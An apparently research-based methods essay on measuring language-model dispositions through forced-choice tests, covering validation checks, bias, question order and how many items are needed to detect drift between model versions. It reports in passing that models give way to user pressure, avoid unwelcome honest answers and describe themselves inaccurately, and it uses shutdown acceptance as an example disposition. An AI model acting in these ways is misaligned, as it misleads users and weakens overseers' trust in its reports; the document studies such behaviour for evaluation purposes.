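GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9, and an optimisation program then chose the pairs. The two statements in a pair differed in rated desirability by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.18. The models' ratings of 100 personality adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, but the researchers didn't compare the models' ratings of the statements with human ratings.

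Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took both tests while playing 50 invented people, or personas, with known personality profiles. They answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers measured the effect of the second instruction as:

effect = average shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

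With separate ratings, every model moved in the desirable direction on every trait. The shifts were much smaller with matched pairs, though some models still showed a noticeable effect. Matched pairs also made the estimated profiles less accurate. Their correlation with the true profiles usually fell, but it stayed above 0.50 for most models, which the researchers consider acceptable.

This trade-off is harder to judge because the paired test collected 30 answers per persona and the ordinary test collected 60. That difference alone was likely to make the paired test recover profiles less accurately. Noisier estimates also spread out the shifts, which lowers the effect because the researchers divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. An average shift of 0.5 gives an effect of 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.5 if it is 1.0. Noise alone is unlikely to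 explain the smaller effect, because the average honest and good-impression profiles were also closer together in the paired test.

The personas show only that a format can recover a profile the tester assigned, because nobody has a true profile of a model's own dispositions to compare with the results. Matching the options on social desirability can also remove something the tester wants to measure. If developers have trained a model to be honest, the answer that sounds best may also be the one that reflects its disposition.

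### Why choices among traits give relative scores

When a test asks a model to choose between two traits, the choice depends only on the difference between them. Suppose a model's attachment to honesty, kindness and caution is 3, 2 and 1 in one version and 6, 5 and 4 in the next. The gaps between the three values are the same in both versions, so the model's choices don't change. If only honesty falls, the test will show kindness and caution rising, although neither has changed.

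In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), six models ranked statements in groups of three, with each statement about a different trait. A positively worded statement earned its trait 1 point in first place, 0 in second and −1 in third. The scores for three such statements always add up to zero, so one trait can gain only if another loses. A high score for conscientiousness then shows that it ranks above the model's other traits, not that the model is more conscientious than another model. Negatively worded statements are scored in reverse, so the scores in groups that mix the two kinds need not add up to zero.

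Ranking can also exaggerate small differences. Conscientiousness and agreeableness scored almost the same when rated separately, but conscientiousness ranked clearly higher for most models. A small preference could produce that gap if it always decided the ranking.

The study reports greater consistency for rankings (0.78 to 0.93) than for separate ratings (0.33 to 0.85), but it measures consistency differently in each case. The ranking figure is how often two statements keep the same order when the list is rearranged, and random answers would score about 0.66. The rating figure is one minus a seventh of the gap between the positive and converted negative items. That gap is twice the size of the bias b that Meyer and colleagues measure. GPT-4o's rating score of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale.

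Okada and colleagues use a statistical model called Thurstonian item response theory to recover scores that can be compared across language models. Each statement's appeal is the trait multiplied by a loading, which is how strongly the statement reflects the trait. The choice between two statements depends on the difference in their appeal. If the loadings are 1.0 and 0.8 and both traits rise by 0.5, that difference changes by only 0.1. The answers therefore contain little information about the overall level of the traits.

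Matching on desirability makes this worse. In all 30 of their pairs, both statements describe the desirable side of a trait or both describe the undesirable side, so a similar rise in every desirable trait mostly cancels out. Instructions to make a good impression produce this kind of shift, which probably explains part of the format's success. But if a new version of a model had really become kinder, calmer and more conscientious, the test would largely miss that change too.

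Pairing a desirable statement with an undesirable one would reveal the overall level, but it would also bring back the social desirability that matching removes. A tester who needs to detect a general change can instead add separate items about each disposition, worded in both directions. An item whose two options are opposite ends of one disposition, such as accepting or resisting shutdown, doesn't need these extra items, because the choice between its options directly measures that disposition.

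## Testing whether the readout measures the disposition

Even after a tester balances an item's orders, letters and wording, the resulting number may not predict anything the model does. The table lists checks for this, roughly from least to most work.

| Check | Extra work | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | A second run | The score is not mostly noise | Whether a stable bias produces it |
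| Identical options | A few dozen prompts | The procedure does not create a preference from nothing | Whether the model responds to real differences |
| Paraphrases | A run for each new wording | The result does not depend on one phrasing | Whether the model is only recognising the topic |
| Label probabilities against written answers | A run with full replies | The probabilities match what the model would write | Whether it would act that way |
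| Other answer formats | New prompts and a new parser | The result survives a change of format | Whether it holds outside direct questions |
| Open-ended answers | Samples and people to rate them | The score predicts what the model writes unprompted by options | Whether it predicts actions |
| Behaviour | Tasks in which the model acts | The score predicts actions in those tasks | Whether it predicts actions elsewhere |

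### Repeating the test

Most automated tests easily pass the first check, but a bias alone can produce consistent scores, just as it can produce high alphas in one-sided personality questionnaires.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that a model's self-reports can be repeatable without matching its behavior. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times. Scores on the five resulting scales correlated at 0.965 or more between runs, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was 0.09.

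Low reliability is still worth finding, because it limits how well a test can agree with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the other measure)

If the test has a reliability of 0.97 and the behavioural measure 0.62, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.78. A tester who doesn't know both reliabilities can't tell a weak relationship from a noisy measurement.

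### Identical options

In a balanced two-option test, a pair of identical options cannot reveal a spurious content preference, because swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged. L1 and L2 are then equal, so the measured content preference is zero whatever the model does. Any other result points to randomness in the answers or a software fault, such as a failure to convert letters back into options. The identical pair does measure the combined bias p + t, but Buchanan and Foster found that this bias can be much larger on identical pairs than on ordinary ones.

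The check is more informative when the model may also declare a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that judge which of two answers is better. They call a preference between exact copies "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark. They used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers labelled better or worse. For each task, they showed the judge the better answer beside a copy of itself and, separately, beside a worse answer of similar length.

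A judge passed the first test if the results showed that it had a preference between copies in fewer than 5% of cases. It passed the second if the lower 95% bound on how often it chose the better answer was at least 75%. Each judge worked under both neutral and strict instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Preferences between copies | Better answer chosen (lower bound) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
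| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% (78%) | Both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% (54%) | Copies only |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% (85%) | Usefulness only |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% (82%) | Both |

The strict Qwen judge never preferred one copy of an answer to the other, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also pass that test. When one answer was better, the strict judge failed to choose it in 84 of 204 comparisons, 67 of which it called ties. When it did choose, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% under neutral instructions, so the strict wording mainly made it choose less often.

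The neutral gpt-oss sample is too small to rule out an error rate above the 5% limit. Two errors in 102 leave a rate of up to 6% possible, but they don't show that the true rate is above 5%. Even with no errors, a tester needs 59 pairs to rule out a rate of 5% at 95% confidence.

A model can also pass a test on copied text and still choose by position when the answers differ. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of copies. Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of different answers built to meet the same requirements. It never declared a tie, and in 58 pairs it chose by position. Qwen2.5-14B, which also passed on copies, chose by position in 32 of the 60 pairs and preferred the same answer in both orders in another 27.

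Balancing would cancel the 32 choices made by position but count the 27 consistent choices as a content preference. For a disposition test, the most useful version of this check therefore pairs two options that describe the same choice in different words, so that any preference remaining after balancing is for the wording.

Testers should check each group of items separately, because an average can hide a failure in one group. In a larger run with 485 tasks, a different judge under strict instructions agreed with the labels in 80% of comparisons overall but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions.

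### Paraphrases

If a model's average preference on an item is 0.4 in log-odds and rewording shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one paraphrase in five would reverse the preference. Running several paraphrases measures this spread, but they still count as one item in the statistics. The comparison between paraphrases should cover the size of the preference as well as its sign, because in the FLIPACT test most models stayed reluctant to act under every wording, but how reluctant they were varied.

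A model may answer paraphrases consistently because they share words that reveal which disposition is being tested. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that established questionnaire items contain words that let a model recognise which trait they measure. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. At least one paraphrase should therefore avoid naming the disposition. For example, an item about accepting shutdown could describe an administrator about to stop a process, without using the word "shutdown".

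### Question order and saturated answers

Asking several questions in one conversation creates another problem, because each answer can affect the next. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when the interviewer asked about him first, and 57% did when the interviewer asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%).

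This regularity is the QQ equality, short for quantum question, because a model of question order borrowed from quantum theory predicts it:

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

The equality allows question order to change the answers, as long as the chance of giving different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders. It holds approximately in 72 sets of human data, so it might serve as a test of whether a model answers a series of questions as people do.

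*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* applied the QQ equality to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the label probabilities for 18 pairs of questions. Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02, but a pass meant little because, for 17 of the 18 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99% at most of the points measured.

A model that almost always answers Yes can pass trivially. Suppose it answers Yes to each question with probability 0.999, regardless of what came before. Its two answers then differ with probability 2 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.002, in both orders, so q is zero. The results for one of the 18 pairs were almost exactly like this, with no measurable effect of order on either answer.

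Another pair passed even though order had a large effect:

| Order | Yes to both | No to both | Answers differ | 
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0% |
| B first | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The share of Yes answers fell from 38.7% to zero when the order changed. The two answers always matched, so q was still zero.

Saturated answers can still fail the test, and 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality. If near-certain answers flip with the order, q can jump almost to 1 or −1. For one pair, q moved from −0.01 to −1.00 when the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent. For another, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and 0.92 with the other, so the combined value of 0.18 did not represent either result.

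A pass without saturation would not reveal how the model answers either. Let a and b be the chances of Yes when each question comes first. A model that repeats its first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question independently, gives different answers with probability:

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The formula is the same in both orders, so this simple habit satisfies the equality exactly while still producing order effects.

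In a disposition test, asking each item in a new conversation is safest. The tester should also report how many items are saturated.

### Label probabilities and written answers

Testers who read label probabilities assume that the model would write the more likely label as its answer. Two 2024 papers by Wang and colleagues, including *Look at the Text*, tested this assumption on earlier models. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026), the most likely first token often differed from the answer the model went on to write, especially in models that followed instructions poorly. Written answers also changed less than label probabilities when the options were reordered, even after the probabilities were corrected for bias.

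When the prompt requires a single letter or number, sampled answers usually agree with the model's answer probabilities. In the seven models for which Contreras could read those probabilities, average sampled scores correlated at 0.999 with scores calculated from them. This agreement shows little more than that the scoring works. The comparison is more informative when the model writes a sentence or reasons before it answers.

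Checking the readout matters most when the two versions being compared differ in training. Wigbels and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on web pages from individual people's search histories. On control questions with four options, the trained copies scored at chance, 25%, when the researchers scored the letters they chose. The same copies got 70–72% right when scored by the likelihood of each option's full text, compared with 50% for the original model. Training had damaged the models' use of letters but not their ability to answer. A tester who scored only the letters could mistake the same kind of damage for a lost disposition.

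Scoring the full text is also biased, towards phrases that are common in any context. By that measure, training seemed to raise the models' agreement with each person's own quiz answers by 5 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted the likelihood of each option's text without the question.

### Forced choice, yes-no and open restatement

A tester can also ask for the same judgement in different formats. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measured models' tendency to give way to a user in this way. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 240 short moral stories, read one line from the user, and answered again. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, and others disputed the answer without proposing another. The effect of a line was the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed in otherwise identical conversations without it.

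The models gave their second answers as a lettered choice, as Yes or No, or as an open restatement, which is a free reply that ends with a fixed line stating the verdict. The researchers balanced order and phrasing separately within each format.

When the user asserted an opinion, the formats ranked the models similarly, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 between pairs of formats. When the user only disputed the answer, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.63. A tester who had validated the lettered format on opinions would therefore have been wrong to rely on it for disputes, even though opinions and disputes seem to test the same weakness.

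The format also changed how closely giving way to opinions appeared to be related to giving way to disputes. In open restatement, the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. The correlation was 0.47 with lettered choices, which could be due to chance with only ten models, and 0.65 with Yes or No. A tester using only yes-no questions might conclude that models have one general tendency to give way.

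Part of that agreement came from the word No. The researchers asked whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable, and measured how far the two Yes rates together exceeded the 100% expected of a consistent model:

β = P(Yes to "wrong") + P(Yes to "acceptable") − 1

Before any pressure, β was within 6.6 percentage points of zero on the moral stories. Under pressure, it usually moved towards No, by as much as 26.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only the phrasing in which a changed verdict is a Yes, the correlation between the two kinds of pressure was 0.34 instead of 0.65.

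Averaging the two phrasings removes such a bias only if the bias shifts the chance of Yes by the same amount in both. Suppose a model answers Yes to "wrong" 98% of the time and Yes to "acceptable" 2% of the time, and pressure lowers each chance of Yes by up to 10 points. Yes to "wrong" falls to 88%, but Yes to "acceptable" can fall only to zero, which counts as judging the action wrong 100% of the time. The average falls from 98% to 94%, so the model appears to have changed its judgment in 4% of cases when only its tendency to answer Yes has changed.

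### Stated values and behaviour

By 2024, researchers were comparing language models' questionnaire answers with what the models write when given no options, as *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) did for political values. Later studies have tested the link between the two more widely, and several found it weak.

For the comparison behind the 0.09 figure, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts from the 25 models. Three model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated some of them. People and judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' answers about themselves mostly didn't match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was the only trait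 on which self-descriptions and ratings showed much agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

Model judges can make a questionnaire look better than it is. Models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with the user correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. This is one of several comparisons and only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to have people rate at least part of the sample.

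Song and colleagues compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies to real users' questions. Earlier work had linked each reply to particular values and traits. Two questionnaires about values agreed with each other at 0.74 but with the reply probabilities at only 0.31 and 0.28. The personality questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.77 but with the reply probabilities at only 0.26 and 0.11. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found close to their own thinking. This comparison somewhat favors people, because rating how similar a reply feels is itself a kind of questionnaire.

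Test scores can even be negatively correlated with the behavior they are meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist way in practical tasks tended to get the lowest scores on tests of sexism and racism.

The questionnaires in the first two studies mostly used rating scales, so forced-choice tests won't necessarily fail in the same way. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied forced choices directly in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers also allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers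 to the questions about values and excluded those answers.

Forcing a choice between values that a model ranks about equally can therefore make its answers look inconsistent. But leaving out neutral replies keeps only the model's stronger preferences, so the correlation of 0.7 does not describe the full set of preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because they chose a side too rarely to produce a stable ranking.

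These dilemmas are also hypothetical. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the term "revealed preferences" to models' choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model that is told it controls a runaway trolley has little reason to think it faces a real choice.

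In their own experiments, the researchers had each of 20 models carry out the task it chose. When choosing between a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models picked the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative and of the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers randomised the positions of the options and estimated position bias to remove it.

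This design gives each choice a consequence, though the model still chooses by naming an option. A tester could present the same pairs to a model twice, once as a hypothetical question and once where the model then has to do the task it chose. If the choices differ, the hypothetical answers are a poor guide even to a closely similar decision.

Wang and colleagues describe other results that support the same conclusion. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and the actions they chose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to make the models work harder and found no reliable effect.

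### Invalid readout or different dispositions

Low agreement may mean that the readout is invalid because the picks depend on the format, the expected answer or a weak tie-break. It may instead mean that the model has different dispositions in different settings, just as a person can be cautious with money and reckless on a motorcycle. In that case, a forced choice could correctly measure how the model chooses when asked directly but not how it acts in a long task.

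In the sycophancy study, the dispute rankings changed with the answer format even though the stories and user lines were the same, which looks like a fault of the readout. But the models also responded differently to opinions and disputes within one format, so "giving way to users" may not be a single disposition.

To decide between the explanations, a tester can measure the behaviour twice in the setting where it occurs, using separate samples. The tester then writes two sets of forced-choice items, one closely describing that setting and one about the disposition in general.

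| Behaviour agrees with itself | Closely matched items predict it | General items predict it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | The behavioural measure is too noisy to decide |
| Yes | Yes | No | The disposition depends on the setting |
| Yes | No | No | The readout is invalid for this behaviour |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The readout is valid for this behaviour |

The matched items first need to be checked for problems with order, wording and format, since these alone could cause a failure. Contreras's data come close to this test but are inconclusive. The average correlation stayed near zero (0.01) when only the prompts written for each scale were counted, but each scale had just four such prompts and the ratings were unreliable.

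Comparing models with one another also takes about 85 models, more than most studies have, for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between choices and actions. Comparing choices and actions within one model is more practical. A tester can use 100 scenarios, each in a forced-choice version and a version in which the model acts, and check whether the model acts as it said it would in each.

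Comparing two versions of the same model can be useful even if the readout correlates poorly with the disposition across models. Suppose each model's readout is its disposition plus an offset that comes from how it handles the format, and the offsets have four times the variance of the dispositions. Across models, the readout then correlates with the disposition at 1/√5, or about 0.45. If two versions of one model share the same offset, subtracting their scores removes it, and the difference can still reflect a change in the disposition.

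But training can alter the offset too, as happened when the copies that Wigbels and colleagues trained lost their ability to answer by letter. The most direct way to test whether the readout measures the disposition is to change a model's disposition on purpose and see whether the readout changes accordingly.

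## Calculating the smallest shift the test can detect

An unchanged model rarely gets exactly the same score twice, and its score would also change with a different set of items. A tester who finds a gap of 3 percentage points between an old and a new version of a model therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. The tester can judge this from the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited items and answers would give. The standard error also determines the minimum detectable shift, the smallest change in the readout that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%.

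### Pairing the answers by item

The tester should give both versions the same items in the same orders and compare them one item at a time. For each item, the tester works out how often each version chose the target over both orders, then subtracts the old rate from the new one. The average of these differences is the measured shift. If the differences have a standard deviation s over n items, then:

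standard error = s / √n

With 30 items and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √30, or 2.74 points.

This is standard statistics, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for language model evaluations. Many testers instead compare the two overall averages, as if each version had answered different questions. The two methods give these standard errors, where r is the correlation between the versions' scores across items:

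unpaired = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

paired = √(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × r × SE_old × SE_new)

Items usually differ far more from one another than two versions of a model do. Suppose the choice rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across items in each version, and r is 0.875. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives the standard error of 2.74 above. Without pairing, the same answers give a standard error of 7.75, nearly three times as large. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 58 models on 80 shared items, and pairing reduced the smallest detectable gap by 41%.

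### Why 2.8 standard errors

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester reports a change only if the measured shift is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

minimum detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

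In the example this is 7.7 points. Turning the formula around gives the number of items a tester needs:

n = (2.8 × s / shift)²

Detecting a 5-point shift when the standard deviation is 15 takes 71 items, because (2.8 × 15 / 5)² = 70.6. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many items.

| Shift to detect | Items if s = 10 points | Items if s = 15 points | Items if s = 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
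| 10 points | 8 | 18 | 49 |
| 5 points | 32 | 71 | 196 |
| 3 points | 88 | 196 | 545 |
| 2 points | 196 | 441 | 1,225 |
| 1 point | 784 | 1,764 | 4,900 |

The tester has to estimate s beforehand, from a pilot or an earlier comparison. The same formulas work for a readout in log-odds if s is also in log-odds.

A test with an 80% chance of detection misses one real change in five. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a safety monitor may want better odds, since missing a harmful change can be the worse mistake. Raising the probability to 90% multiplies the detectable shift by 1.16, to 8.9 points in the example, and raising it to 95% multiplies it by 1.29, to 9.9 points.

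*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) stresses that the minimum detectable shift is not a threshold for significance. The 30-item test counts any measured shift of at least 5.4 points as significant, so it would detect a true shift of 5 points about 45% of the time and a true shift of 3 points about 19% of the time. It would detect the 3-point shift only when chance had inflated the measurement to at least 1.8 times the true value. A small test will therefore often overestimate the shifts it detects.

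The same paper gives a version of the formula for tests in which each item yields a single yes-or-no result per version. Items on which both versions give the same result carry no information about which way the model moved. What matters is the share of items that changed, p:

minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × √(p / n)

If 10 of 100 items changed, this gives a smallest detectable shift of 8.9 points. Nearly all ten would have to change in the same direction, and an exact test requires nine to do so.

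These figures are optimistic, partly because the test has so few items. The factor of 2.8 assumes that the average difference follows a normal curve and that the tester knows s, but 30 items give only an uncertain estimate of s. Allowing for this with the t distribution raises the smallest detectable shift from 7.7 points to about 7.9. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the normal curve are inadequate below a few hundred data points. They are even less reliable when most items show no difference and a few show a large one, because a sample of 30 may contain none of those few.

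Testing many dispositions at once also raises the smallest detectable shift. A tester who checks ten dispositions at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it raises the factor from 2.8 to 3.65 and the detectable shift from 7.7 to 10 points. The increase can be larger with more comparisons. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 models with one another, correcting for all the comparisons raised the smallest difference detectable with 100 paired observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

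### Paraphrases and repeated draws are not new items

Suppose each of the 30 items has six paraphrases, which makes 180 prompts. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, dividing by √180 gives a standard error of 1.49 points, and the minimum detectable shift is then 4.2 points. These figures would be right only if the six paraphrases were as unlike one another as six separate items.

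In reality, a model that has changed its answer to one paraphrase has probably changed its answer to the others. If ρ is the correlation between the differences within an item, and m is the number of prompts per item, the true variance exceeds the naive one by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ρ at 0.475, the design effect is 3.4, which multiplies the standard error by 1.84 and brings it back to 2.74. The 180 prompts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the smallest shift the test can detect is 7.7 points rather than 4.2.

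The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to average all the answers to an item, over paraphrases, orders and draws, before calculating anything else. The tester then has 30 numbers and divides their standard deviation by √30. Kaplan avoids it by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the data and seeing how much the result varies. Each new sample includes or omits an item together with all its paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically and also handles repeated answers to one question.

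Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for related questions, using the results of real Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in many languages, it was 1.88 times. Translations of one question are much like paraphrases of one item. Items written from a shared template also require this correction. In *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test with 100 planned pairs, allowing for related items raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations.

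Kaplan reports that Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true minimum detectable shift is 1.7 to 2.5 times the one calculated from those standard errors.

Some errors affect every item equally, so adding items doesn't reduce them. Such an error can arise when a tester estimates a model's letter bias and subtracts it. An estimate from five items, as in the PriDe example, can have a standard error of 0.22 in log-odds. If the tester makes a separate estimate for each version, and the target always has the letter A, the two errors together contribute a standard error of about 0.31 to the comparison. The test then can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.9, even with thousands of items.

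Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) reports the same problem in a different kind of test, which examines a model's internals for signs that it has seen exam questions before. The test subtracted an estimated baseline and treated it as exact. When Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline, the p-value of one result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### What extra draws can and cannot buy

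When a tester samples picks, the differences between versions vary for two reasons. The change may really be larger on some items than on others, and each choice rate is also a noisy estimate from a limited number of draws. Miller separates the two:

variance of the differences = item variance + (draw variance, old) / K + (draw variance, new) / K

Here K is the number of draws per item from each version. Only the last two terms shrink as K grows.

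If a model chooses the target about half the time in each order, one draw has a variance of 2,500 in squared percentage points, so the two draw terms add up to 5,000 / K. The standard deviation of 15 in the example is a variance of 225, which could then be the sum of an item variance of 100 and, with 40 draws, a draw variance of 125. The table gives results for the 30-item test with other numbers of draws.

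| Draws per item from each version | Standard deviation of differences | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5 | 12.5 points |
| 20 | 18.7 | 9.6 points |
| 40 | 15.0 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.2 | 6.3 points |
| 400 | 10.6 | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.1 points |

Increasing the draws per item from 10 to 40 greatly reduces the smallest shift the test can detect. But with these 30 items, the test can't detect a 5-point shift even with 400 draws per item, or with any larger number. With 71 items, 40 draws per item are enough.

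Spreading the same number of draws over more items is always at least as good for estimating the average shift. The 30-item test uses 1,200 draws per version. Spreading them over 120 items, ten each, would lower the detectable shift from 7.7 to 6.3 points. However, this would require writing 90 more good items, and ten draws per item would be too few to tell whether the model is picking the same letter regardless of which option it labels.

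*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, running a task 13 times gave about as much information as running it once, so only adding more tasks could have made the test more sensitive.

In evaluations of ability, by contrast, draw noise usually exceeds item noise once the comparison is paired, as Wang (2025) found by comparing many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowered that threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many draws as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only questions with correct answers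 and did not adjust for related questions, so a tester should measure both kinds of noise on the disposition items themselves.

In Miller's example of 198 questions, going from one draw to ten lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Those numbers correspond to a correlation of one third between the two models. Miller assumes one half, which would give about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

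Using label probabilities removes draw noise completely, so the last row of the table applies with only one run per orientation. Setting the temperature to zero also removes it, but Miller advises against this. Temperature zero rounds each item's choice rate to 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between items if the model's rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

A tester who cares only about these 30 items can leave out the item variance. The minimum detectable shift in the example is then 5.7 points with 40 draws, but a result of no change would apply only to these items, not to others that test the same disposition. Wang considers this reasonable only when the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

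### How a strong bias hides a change

All of these calculations are in percentage points of the choice rate, and a strong letter or position bias changes what a percentage point means. Let d be the content preference and b the combined bias, as in the algebra for two options. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns log-odds into a probability. The target has log-odds of d + b in the order that favours it and d − b in the other, so its average choice rate is:

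rate = ½ × [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

To see how strongly the rate responds to a change in preference, take the slope of this curve. The slope of σ(x) is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which has the same value at b and −b. At d = 0, the slope of the rate is therefore σ(b) × (1 − σ(b)). Without bias it is one quarter. Dividing one by the other gives the responsiveness relative to an unbiased model:

relative responsiveness = 4 × σ(b) × (1 − σ(b))

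At b = 4, σ(b) is 0.982 and the result is 0.071, so the same change in preference moves the choice rate only about one fourteenth as far as it does at b = 0.

| Combined bias b | Relative responsiveness | Rise in choice rate when d goes from 0 to 0.4 | Draws needed, relative to no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.9 points | 1 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 7.8 points | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4.2 points | 2.4 |
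| 3 | 0.18 | 1.8 points | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.7 points | 14 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.1 points | 101 |

A signal that is 14 times weaker would normally take about 200 times as many draws to find, because the number of draws needed grows with the square of that factor. Here it takes only 14 times as many. The bias makes the model give the same letter nearly every time in each order, so the variance of a draw also falls by a factor of 14. The tester gets this benefit only by calculating the variance separately for each order, rather than pooling the draws and treating them as 50–50 coin tosses.

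The lower noise also makes a biased test misleading. With 30 items, 40 draws per item, no real preference and no item variance, the minimum detectable shift is 5.7 points without bias and 1.5 points with a bias of 4, so the biased test looks almost four times as precise. But it is less sensitive to changes in the log-odds of preference. The smallest change it can detect is 0.86, compared with 0.23 for the unbiased test.

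Two versions may be fully locked, both answering B in every draw on every item, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the fairness dilemma. Every difference is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the formula gives a minimum detectable shift of zero. The test looks perfectly precise, although it may barely respond to a change in preference. Suppose a model has a bias of 8 and a preference of 3, strong enough to choose the target 95% of the time if there were no bias. It would still give the same letter in all 40 draws about 87% of the time. The old version could therefore have had that preference and the new one none, even though the readout is 0.50 for both.

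A minimum detectable shift in percentage points should therefore always be reported with the share of locked items. A standard error of zero is a reason to check which letters the model chose, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that the test is good.

Using label probabilities avoids this loss of sensitivity if the biases are additive, because the bias b cancels in the balanced log-odds. A change of 0.4 in the preference then moves the readout by 0.4 whether the bias is 0 or 6. Converting sampled picks into log-odds doesn't help in the same way, because forty identical picks don't show how strongly the model leans toward that letter.

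### What a result of no change leaves possible

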